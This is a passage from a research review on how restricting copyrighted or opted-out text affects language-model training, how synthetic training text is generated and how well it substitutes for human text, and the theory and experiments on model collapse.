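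The gain almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. Training on the larger collection was then only 0.6% better than training on the smaller one. The researchers couldn't tell whether a model already trained on a lot of text gains little from more text of any kind, or whether Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar books and newspapers. If it did, the comparison is weak evidence about what models lose without them.

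Even for the models trained from scratch, the advantage shrank from 6.7% to 2.9% after a short round of post-training on nearly 5,000 written instructions.

Norwegian is a hard case for a developer because so much of its good text is in the library. Restricted books and newspapers made up a third of the larger collection, while Fan and colleagues removed only 8 to 12% of FineWeb-Edu. A frontier developer, which trains on many languages at once, is closer to the Mistral case.

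The study also led to a small, unplanned test of removing text. After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, which had been in the smaller collection under an earlier agreement. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed as well as the originals.

### Training only on permitted text

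A developer that removes opted-out sites still has the text of everyone who hasn't objected, most of it under copyright. A stricter rule would allow only text that is in the public domain or has an open licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it. Much less text meets that standard. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) puts the three best-known collections at 1.35 trillion tokens for KL3M and about 2 trillion each for Common Corpus and the Common Pile.

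The text that remains is also unrepresentative of what people write. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, because its compilers rejected even Wikipedia's licence, which requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. Almost half of Gienapp and colleagues' German collection is news, but its largest newspaper archive stops in 1994.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, research papers, software, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out text written by language models because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. They used a filtered version of the collection to train two 7-billion-parameter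 models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

The model from the shorter run beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on code and academic knowledge. It trailed on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how an everyday scene continues, and on PIQA, which covers practical household tasks. Kandpal and colleagues think its training data lacked personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, which few people publish under an open licence. The model from the longer run was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models also trained on 2 trillion tokens, although its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times.

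Those rivals date from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat both Comma models on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues call the comparison unfair because Qwen3 had 18 to 36 times as much training. But a developer that uses only permitted text can't get 36 trillion different tokens, so the restriction is partly responsible for the shorter training.

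Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by giving every collection the same amount of training. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on nine collections, using the same method, and averaged the results of 11 tests. Comma's text and the English part of Common Corpus did worse than all the curated web collections at every model size they tried.

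| Training text | Tokens read | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ (filtered web, partly synthetic) | 1 trillion | 67 |
| DCLM (filtered web) | 1 trillion | 64 |
| FineWeb-Edu (filtered web) | 1 trillion | 60 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 57 |
| MixtureVitae (mostly permitted, partly synthetic) | 300 billion | 56 |
| Comma (permitted) | 300 billion | 50 |
| Common Corpus, English part (permitted) | 300 billion | 47 |

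A model trained on 300 billion tokens of Comma's text scored 7 points lower than one trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Increasing the FineWeb-Edu training to 1 trillion tokens added only 3 points. For a model this small, the loss from using only permitted text was therefore larger than the gain from a threefold increase in computing power. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found no measurable loss on similar tests when they removed opted-out sites.

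The results were slightly better for Comma's text in Kandpal and colleagues' own comparison, which trained each model on only 28 billion tokens. The model trained on Comma's text beat those trained on KL3M and Common Corpus on every test. It also beat the model trained on FineWeb, the general web corpus that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, on academic and science questions, but did worse on most of the others.

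How a collection is put together matters as well as its licences. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of only 211 billion tokens, including a large amount of synthetic instructions and worked reasoning. Training on it gave nearly as good results as training on FineWeb-Edu, but most of the catching up was on two tests where familiarity with exam-style questions helps. On the other nine, it averaged 59%, compared with 64% for FineWeb-Edu. Nguyen, May and colleagues also apply a looser standard than Kandpal and colleagues, because they include some government websites without an explicit licence on the grounds that copying them is probably fair use.

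### Apertus and the problem of comparison

Apertus is the largest of these models, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, but it follows a looser rule that excludes only websites that had opted out. It scored 65.2% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge in many subjects, according to *Apertus*. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 83.3%. On tests of general language understanding, Apertus and Llama scored about the same, at 67.5% and 67.3%.

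The 10.7-point gap on MMLU may be partly due to factors other than respecting opt-outs. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters and the same filters, was only 1.8 points behind the Llama model of its size. The large Apertus model also did worse than the small one on questions about Switzerland (60.2% against 62.1%), which suggests that something went wrong in its training. Its developers suspect that they set the learning rate too low. About 40% of the training text was also in languages other than English, which would lower the score on an English test.

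Part of the gap may still be due to larger models gaining more from restricted text. To test this, the developers would have had to train another 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text.

### Would a frontier model lose more?

Fan and colleagues' small models knew too little to lose much when restricted text was left out. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained with text from opted-out sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without it answered 27.5%. Guessing would get 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 89.8% correctly.

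GPT-4o might have learned the answers from the *Times*, or from other sites that covered the same events. It might also be good at spotting which answer sounds right. DeepSeek-R1 got 91.7% without seeing the articles and 99.0% with them, so the articles could add at most about 7 points for a strong model. We don't know how much worse either model would have done if its developer had collected nothing from the *Times*.

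Leaving out restricted text could hurt a larger model either more or less than a small one. Larger models memorize a passage after fewer exposures, so they may retain something from a single article in a specialist journal that a small model would forget. But they are also trained on far more text, which is more likely to contain the same fact elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the differences between collections grew with model size, and MixtureVitae rose from eighth of nine for the smallest models to fourth for the largest. Fan and colleagues found that, with longer training, the gap generally shrank on Pinocchio but grew on medical questions. A result close to zero at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore only weak evidence about a frontier model.

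The tests are another reason for caution, since hardly any require the model to write more than a few words. The Norwegian study measured how varied and readable the models' writing was, and fiction improved that score by 7.8% even as it lowered the overall score. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests of creative writing and of understanding a plot. Until such tests exist, we can infer very little about the books in the authors' lawsuits from a finding that novels don't help.

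None of the tests focus on local news that only one paper reports, either.

Finally, adding up the value of each publisher doesn't give the value of all of them together. Large papers cover much of the same news, so losing any one of them may barely affect a model, even if losing all of them would make it worse. The removal of 1,158 news publishers comes closest to testing this, but it took away only the publishers' own websites. It left copies of their articles elsewhere, along with everything other people had written after reading the news, such as blog posts, encyclopedia articles and forum arguments. Researchers would have to remove all of that too to test a model trained without journalism.

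## How is synthetic text made, and how well does it replace human text?

In the removal experiments, researchers mostly replaced restricted text with other human text. Developers can also replace it with model-generated text. The highest-scoring collection in Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison was already partly synthetic, and developers have trained some recent models on trillions of synthetic tokens.

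There is much stronger evidence for using synthetic text to supplement human text than to replace it. A developer that obeys opt-outs only needs a supplement, because it can still use most of the web.

### Rephrasing a web page

The most widely used method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document in another style or format. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to the model and a sample of its output. The original document for that sample is an online shop's page for a Porsche 911 intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a turbocharged engine. The page opens with stray menu text and gives the product's name three times. According to the page, the part has "100% more cooling area than the stock unit" (the one the car came with) and 35% more than any other replacement, which allows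 the engine to produce more power. The page ends by listing every model year from 1978 to 1989.

The researchers gave this page to Mistral 7B, a small open model, and asked it to rewrite the content as a full article in the style of Wikipedia. The model dropped the menu text and wrote three paragraphs of complete sentences. It kept both percentages but added sales talk, calling the intercooler "an ideal choice" for people who want better performance.

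When the researchers asked for questions and answers instead, the model wrote nine pairs. One correctly explains what the larger size does for the engine. Another gives the cooling area of the stock unit as 100% more than the stock unit. The model also misread the shop's phrase "bolts in stock location", which means that the part attaches where the original did. It treated "bolts" as a noun and wrote a question about where to install them. Training another model on this text would expose it to the mistakes as well as the facts.

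Rewritten text can help train a model even when it adds no new facts, because it leaves out clutter and presents the same material in several forms, including the questions that users will later ask.

Developers can also train the rewriting model to make fewer mistakes. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter model. It wrote eight versions of each document, other programs scored them, and training made the high-scoring kinds of rewriting more likely. The scores covered writing quality, faithfulness to the source and usefulness as training data. To estimate usefulness, Yu and Xiong briefly trained a model on a reference set of instructions and answers and measured how far its loss on the new text fell. After the rewriter was trained, 96.1% of its reformatted texts, such as questions and answers, were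 faithful to their sources, up from 34.8% before.

### Writing a textbook from a prompt

A model can also write new material from a topic or an outline. In Kang and colleagues' version, the model read a web page and planned a ten-chapter textbook for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. It then wrote each chapter separately, using only the outline. Chapters were about 450 tokens long and often included exercises and answers.

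The model might use the intercooler page to plan a book on turbocharged engines with a chapter on cooling. Unless the outline mentioned the 35% figure, the chapter couldn't include it, and the model would have to explain cooling from what it had learned in training. That training is good enough for general principles, which thousands of web pages explain, but not for particular events. One sample outline, about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's preparations for a season, has a chapter called "Injury Updates and Rehabilitation". A model with only the outline would have to make up any injury the outline doesn't list. The outline also wrongly describes the Gulf Coast League, a competition, as one of the team's two main training fields.

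This approach is older than large-scale rephrasing. In 2023, the TinyStories project trained very small models from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft then trained its phi models largely on synthetic textbooks, and phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, later released Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. But Microsoft brought back curated web text for later phi models, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias and several European universities.

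Some of the early success may have had little to do with the large model's knowledge. The data-curation company DatologyAI found in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) that simple summaries of web pages could match Cosmopedia as training text. It attributes this to both having more information in each token than ordinary web pages do.

### Growing a dataset from a small collection

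Pleias used a more elaborate method to make SYNTH, a dataset generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 of these are on Wikipedia editors' list of the most important topics, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. Pleias split the 10,000 most important articles into sections and used only the opening summaries of the others on the list.

A 12-billion-parameter model then wrote about 100 questions for each piece of text. Its instructions randomly varied the type of question, the difficulty, the language and the sort of person asking. One in five questions was ambiguous, absurd or based on a mistake, and so had no straightforward answer. Pleias included these to train the finished model to correct users or reply that it didn't know.

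Another model received each question with the original passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It worked toward an answer in notes, called a reasoning trace, and then wrote the answer. The notes use special symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain.

If the intercooler page were in the collection, one question might come from a mechanic asking whether the part fits a 1985 car, and the answer would be yes, with minor modifications. Another question might be why the part fits only cars from the 1990s, and the answer would correct the dates. If the similar passage were about turbochargers, the model could use it to explain why cooler air allows more power.

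Pleias also added other exercises, some made by changing the numbers in about 3,000 arithmetic problems and recalculating the answers. The finished dataset has 78 million examples and almost 80 billion tokens, about a thousand times as much text as the original passages. Pleias trained the generating models on examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so SYNTH also depends on a much larger model.

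### Adding synthetic text to human text

Kang and colleagues compared these kinds of text by training more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on human writing such as Wikipedia articles, books, legal documents and research papers.

In large training runs, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. The researchers saw no sign of model collapse from a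 single round of training on rephrased text.

A frontier developer would probably gain less than this. The experiment used unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, full of pages like the intercooler's, so rewriting had a lot to clean up. Developers normally filter out most of that clutter before training. The trends also suggested that synthetic text helps less when models get larger than when training gets longer, and the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

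*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic text with higher-quality web text by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaging their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on the best existing synthetic collection scored 13.5, no better than the 13.8 for models trained on DCLM, the best filtered web collection. The scores are low because the models are small and the training was short.

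The researchers then had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite FineWeb pages that had high educational ratings. They tried four formats and trained models on the rewrites alone or on an equal mix of rewrites and human text.

| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half human text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
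| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The original FineWeb pages scored 11.8, so even the rewrites alone were better training text than the pages they came from. But only the maths problems beat DCLM without human text mixed in. The other three formats gained between one and two points from the mixture.

Some of the improvement probably comes from synthetic text that resembles the tests. With a better rewriting model, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM. That gain alone would raise a 12-test average by about 1.6 points. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing a better match to the test format with generally better training data. That match may also explain why they found the best share of synthetic text to be 60 to 80%, at least twice Kang and colleagues' figure. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict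 ordinary human writing, where practice at answering questions doesn't help.

Models trained on the rewrites scored lower than models trained on web text on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday situations where the Comma models had also fallen behind. If Kandpal and colleagues are right that the Comma training data lacked blogs, tutorials and hobby writing, the human text that is hardest to replace may be informal writing by ordinary people, such as forum posts, rather than the polished articles that publishers are suing over. Neither test covers current or local events, though, so these results don't show whether synthetic text can replace news about them.

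Developers can also rewrite and use pages that they would normally throw away. Training on half good FineWeb pages and half rewrites of poor ones gave a score of 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone and 8.8 for poor pages alone. A developer that loses 8% of its good text to opt-outs could therefore replace some of that text with rewrites of poor pages it already has, provided it doesn't need the particular facts in the lost text.

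The rewriting model doesn't need to be large. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from going above 1 billion parameters, except with one complicated set of instructions. This held for trained models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote better than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

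Variety in synthetic text mattered more for training than how closely the text followed the prompt. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of the same size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, for maths problems with solutions. Every sampled text from Qwen3 had both parts, compared with 68% of those from SmolLM2. But SmolLM2's text was better for training, apparently because Qwen3's was more repetitive. In a sample of 10,000 texts, 7,619 of Qwen3's began in exactly the same way.

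DatologyAI reports the largest gains for a model of more than a few billion parameters. Its method, BeyondWeb, rephrases good web pages in many styles. DatologyAI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens, 40% from BeyondWeb and 60% from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. The model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained only on RedPajama. It reached the other model's final score after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times faster.

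Part of that speed-up comes from choosing better pages. DatologyAI rephrased a selected part of DCLM, which is already better text than RedPajama, and in this comparison it didn't report results for training on the original versions of those pages. A fairer measure of its method is the 2.7-fold speed-up over training on a mixture that includes Nvidia's synthetic text, which was also made from selected pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that careful rewriting is valuable and difficult.

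### Making a small supply last

These experiments all had enough human text. Yu and Xiong instead tested what happens when a developer has only a tenth of the text recommended for its computing power. Under the usual rule, a model with 1.1 billion parameters should train on 22 billion tokens, so they limited it to 2.2 billion.

They trained one model by repeating the 2.2 billion tokens until it stopped improving. They trained another on the same human text plus rewrites of it. Each time that model's progress stalled, they retrained the rewriter to focus on what the model hadn't yet learned. For comparison, they trained a model on the same total amount of text, about 57 billion tokens of distinct human writing. The table shows average scores on nine tests for three sizes of model, each with a tenth of the recommended human text.

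| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated human text | 46.8 | 51.7 | 54.5 |
| The same text plus rewrites | 50.3 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Distinct human text | 51.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

For the two larger models, a small amount of human text with rewrites worked as well as 17 to 26 times as much human text. Opt-outs remove about 8% of an educational web corpus, whereas this experiment in effect removed about 95%.

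The gain doesn't seem to depend on a more knowledgeable rewriter. When Yu and Xiong built the rewriter from the 400-million-parameter model itself, the model scored 49.8, only slightly below the 50.3 in the table. The 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss on unseen web text was also lower than that of the model trained on repeated text, so the gain did not come only from practice at answering questions.

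But the researchers had kept a random sample of the web, so the remaining text still covered much the same subjects, whereas a publisher's opt-out removes particular sources. The nine tests also mostly cover common sense and school science, and a small model can't store most of the detail in 57 billion tokens anyway. A larger model could store more of it, so losing text might hurt its performance more. Even in this experiment, the 1.1-billion-parameter models did better on HellaSwag when trained on distinct human text, scoring 52.6% against 49.2%.

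Grouping the rewrites can also help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes joining several texts generated from one page into a single long document instead of scattering them through the training data. This improved test results and lowered the loss, including on long computer science papers, and the benefit grew with more versions of each page.

### Replacing human text altogether

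The strongest case for full replacement comes from the SYNTH dataset. In *It's All Training*, Pleias trained three models that differed only in their training text. Each had about 600 million parameters and trained on about 158 billion tokens. One model trained only on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and one on a collection of educational PDFs.

Neither of the models trained on human text could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so Pleias gave them a short round of post-training on conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model had no post-training but still averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, compared with 26.1% for the Wikipedia model and 25.1% for the PDF model. Guessing on four-choice questions would score 25%. On eight open-ended tests, the SYNTH model scored 24.3%, and the others scored 10.2% and 13.5%.

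The comparison with Wikipedia is the most informative, because the Wikipedia model's training data contained nearly all the facts from which Pleias built SYNTH, so the two datasets differed mainly in how they presented those facts. Pleias also retrained the SYNTH model without reasoning traces, and its multiple-choice score hardly changed, so the traces can't explain its lead.

Much of the SYNTH model's lead may still come from practice at answering questions. Nearly all of its training text was questions and answers, while the other two models were trained on about 100 million tokens of them at the end. Wikipedia and PDFs are also weaker baselines than the mixed, filtered web text that developers normally use.

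Qwen3-0.6B is a harder comparison. It is the same size, but Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as the SYNTH model used. The SYNTH model was 4.7 points behind it on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points behind on open-ended ones. It did as well or better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was well behind on tests that require broad knowledge from the web, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Pleias attributes this gap to the limited range of SYNTH's source articles.

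That limitation was clearest when Pleias tested its largest model on various subjects. The model has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. On subjects in the SYNTH articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. On subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters for each token, declined only 7% of the time on those other subjects, and about 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

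Pleias had trained its model to decline to answer rather than make something up, which is the better response. But expanding the source text a thousandfold hadn't given the model information about subjects missing from it. A model built this way without any articles about a town would have almost no information about that town.

SYNTH also did badly in an independent test by Niklaus and colleagues. The version released in 2025 scored 10.0, compared with 11.8 for the good FineWeb pages and 13.8 for DCLM. This result isn't directly comparable with Pleias's, because Niklaus and colleagues trained for only 21 billion tokens and asked questions in a plain format, while Pleias trained for much longer and used the conversational format in which SYNTH is written. Still, a dataset whose value depends this much on the test isn't yet a general replacement for web text.

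SYNTH shows that a small, useful model can be built from Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse, but not that a frontier model could be. Pleias says larger models would need more source articles and new methods for generating code and long tasks. It also expects that large amounts of human text might supply many of the behaviours it had to design by hand.

### What developers use, and what it costs

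Large developers add synthetic text to human text. The best-documented example is Arcee AI's Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters released in 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) states that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model's training data. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 800 billion were code.

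Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40%, close to the share in DatologyAI's experiments. Singh and colleagues don't give the actual share or compare the model with one trained only on human text, which would be very expensive to train at this size.

Other developers have used the method on a similar scale. Nvidia rephrased about 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC collection, according to Niklaus and colleagues. *It's All Training* lists 2026 models from Kimi's Chinese developer among those that rely on rephrasing. Much less is public about the leading closed models. DatologyAI wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had presented synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5 and that xAI had reported using rephrasing for Grok, but DatologyAI gave no amounts for either.

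The cost of generating synthetic text depends mostly on the size of the model that writes it. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are common in AI training. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $44,000. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 chip-hours, which would cost over $1 million at the same price.

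The less compute-intensive method uses little compute relative to training a large model. It produced about 9,200 tokens a second on each chip. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 420 billion operations per token, so an H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would process about 940 tokens a second. Generating a token would therefore take about a tenth as long as training on it once. If a third of the training text were synthetic, generating it would add about 3% to the chip time needed for the training run.

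The share is higher for a model like Trinity Large, which uses only 13 billion of its parameters for each token and so costs less to train. By the same calculation, generating a token would take a little over half as long as training on it. A developer can spread this cost across several models by training them on the same synthetic text.

Small models gain the least from synthetic text once the computing used to generate it is counted. In Yu and Xiong's experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training the rewriter and generating the text took 19% of the total computing time. Pleias needed about 6,100 chip-hours to generate SYNTH, not counting more than 81,000 requests to Gemini. It trained four models on the dataset. Including a share of the generation time, the 600-million-parameter model took 2,379 chip-hours, compared with about 1,000 for each of the two models trained on human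 text.

For general knowledge and everyday skills, a developer with plenty of computing power can replace a lost page at a modest cost by rewriting other pages. But rewriting can't supply a fact that appears only on the lost page.

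## Does synthetic text still depend on human text?

A developer that trains on synthetic text can depend on human writing in three ways. First, rephrasing requires seed text, the human documents that a model rewrites. Second, it requires a teacher model to rewrite them, and today's teachers were trained on human text, much of it copyrighted. Third, some facts, such as the result of yesterday's election, are in neither the seed text nor the teacher until somebody reports them. Rights holders have much more control over some of these sources than others.

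### Seed text

Seed text supplies the particular facts. Pleias's model knew little about subjects outside the Wikipedia articles behind its training data. *It's All Training* also describes the effect of adding seed text on telecommunications, which has a lot of jargon and little specialised training text. On 50 telecom questions marked by another model, the 600-million-parameter model scored 27.8 out of 100 before any extra training. It scored 58.7 after training on rewrites of Wikipedia's telecom articles (about 3 million tokens of seed text), and 67.8 when Pleias also used about 90 million tokens of the industry's technical standards. The standards helped mostly with precise facts and with acronyms, for which the original model had made up plausible expansions.

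Freely reusable text therefore supplied about three quarters of the improvement, and specialised documents supplied the rest. The test had only fifty questions, but the pattern is probably common. A developer always needs some seed text, and for most subjects it can choose from many pages. It needs a particular owner's page only for details that nobody else has written down.

### Teacher models

How much the teacher's own training matters depends on its task. A teacher that rewrites a page has to read and write well, but the facts come from the page. A rewriter with only 1 billion parameters was enough for Yu and Xiong. Anyone can download models of this size, and blocking crawlers now can't remove the writing skill those models learned from earlier crawls. A developer could probably also train a rewriter on permitted text alone, since the 7-billion-parameter Comma models were trained that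 way.

Small models that rewrite text often rely on larger models. For example, to check whether reformatted text was faithful to the original, Yu and Xiong used a program trained on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A teacher model that writes a textbook chapter from an outline has to supply the facts itself. The student model learns whatever the teacher retained from copyrighted books and articles, along with the teacher's mistakes. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that, for statistical estimates, someone who receives only synthetic data can't learn more from it about the original population than the real sample contained. By the same reasoning, a teacher can pass on part of a newspaper archive to a developer that never had access to it, but not an article the teacher was never given.

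After several generations, a teacher model, which generates training text for another model, may itself have learned mostly from other models' output. Many researchers expected this to severely degrade the last models in the chain.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of diversity and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their work as describing an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output no longer resembles the original data.

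The cause is easiest to see with numbers instead of text. Suppose that people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). A statistician measures 100 people and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the average and variance that make her measurements most probable. She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

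The maximum-likelihood variance is the mean squared distance of the measurements from their own average. That average sits in the middle of the sample, closer to the measurements than the true average does, so the estimate tends to come out slightly too low. For n measurements, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover as a special case of their own. With 100 measurements, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation:

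expected variance after 100 generations = 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37

The standard deviation is then about 6 cm. In the original population, about one person in 740 is taller than two metres, but with a standard deviation of 6 cm and the same average, only about one in three million would be. The average also drifts, because each sample misses it slightly in a random direction and nothing corrects these errors. After 100 generations, it is typically about 8 cm off.

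Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The expected variance now stays at 100, but only because a few very unlikely runs end with enormous variances, while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

Rare facts in text disappear in a similar way. If one web page in a million mentions a certain village, and a model generates a million pages that mention things at the same rates, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them mention the village. If none do, a model trained only on those pages cannot learn about the village, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

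### Keeping the original text

Developers who train on synthetic text have no reason to discard their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding the original data with keeping it by training a series of small language models on the TinyStories collection. Each model wrote a new set of stories, the same size as the original, to train the next one.

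When new model-written stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the models got worse with every generation. By the eighth, one wrote about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Adding the new stories to the old ones instead kept the loss level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping a fixed set of original text, whether or not people wrote it.

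They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of a model fitted to the real data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × E. If the data accumulates, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When a developer keeps all its earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. Summed over all batches, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. After 100 generations, it would be 1.63 times the original, compared with 100 times for a developer that replaced its data each generation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression.

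Adding more synthetic text doesn't make up for discarding the original. In another test, Gerstgrasser and colleagues left out the original stories and enlarged the synthetic set each time to match the size of the accumulated set. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data didn't preserve everything either. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

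Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that even if only 1% of the data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model. They also worked mainly with regression, and their result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the training set grows and that the synthetic data has consistent errors that more data doesn't correct.

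With plenty of data, the extra error in their simplest model is about p² × m, where p is the synthetic share and m measures the mismatch between synthetic and real data. This error never reaches zero while p and m stay fixed, but it can be very small. When 1% of the data is synthetic, it is a ten-thousandth of the extra error from training on synthetic data alone, and when a third is synthetic, it is a ninth.

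Dohmatob and colleagues also count data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, a 1954 newspaper is synthetic data for a model that people will ask about the present. Developers train on such mismatched text all the time, and the size of the mismatch is what matters.

The two results are compatible, because one shows that the error stays below a limit and the other that the limit isn't zero. Researchers have used "model collapse" for both, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that delete all earlier data, which no leading developer does. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so he isn't neutral in this dispute, but he and his co-authors accept that losing rare data is a real threat.

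### What happens in more realistic training

By 2025, researchers could test these predictions on pretraining more like a developer's. Kang and colleagues used their experiments to estimate how low the loss would go with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower projected limit than web text alone, the opposite of what Dohmatob and colleagues' theory suggests. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary, but its benefits outweighed that. However, they consider the poorer results of textbook-style text consistent with model collapse. They also trained only one generation and projected the limits from small models.

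Yu and Xiong ran several rounds of rewriting on human text and found that the rewrites kept much the same distribution as the originals. Every round started from the human pages rather than from earlier rewrites, so errors could not build up.

Repeatedly training models on model-generated text still causes problems. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained a model on real medical reports and had it write the same number of synthetic ones. They then trained the next model only on the synthetic reports, continuing this process for four further generations. The reports lost much of their variety of disease. Averages can hide this sort of damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained repeatedly on its own instructions and answers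 could get better at what it already did well and worse at what it did badly.

Developers filter synthetic text heavily, which can worsen the loss of diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a developer that keeps only the top-scoring 5% of generated samples. Generating more samples didn't restore the lost diversity, because the same filter chose among them, but keeping historical data in the mixture helped.

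Developers also collect synthetic text by accident, because many new web pages are machine-written and nobody can reliably identify them all. Turgeman and Tirer studied this situation with normal distributions. In their setup, a statistician keeps all her old data, and each new batch is an unlabelled mixture of real and generated measurements. They proved that her estimates still converge on the true values if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small that share is.

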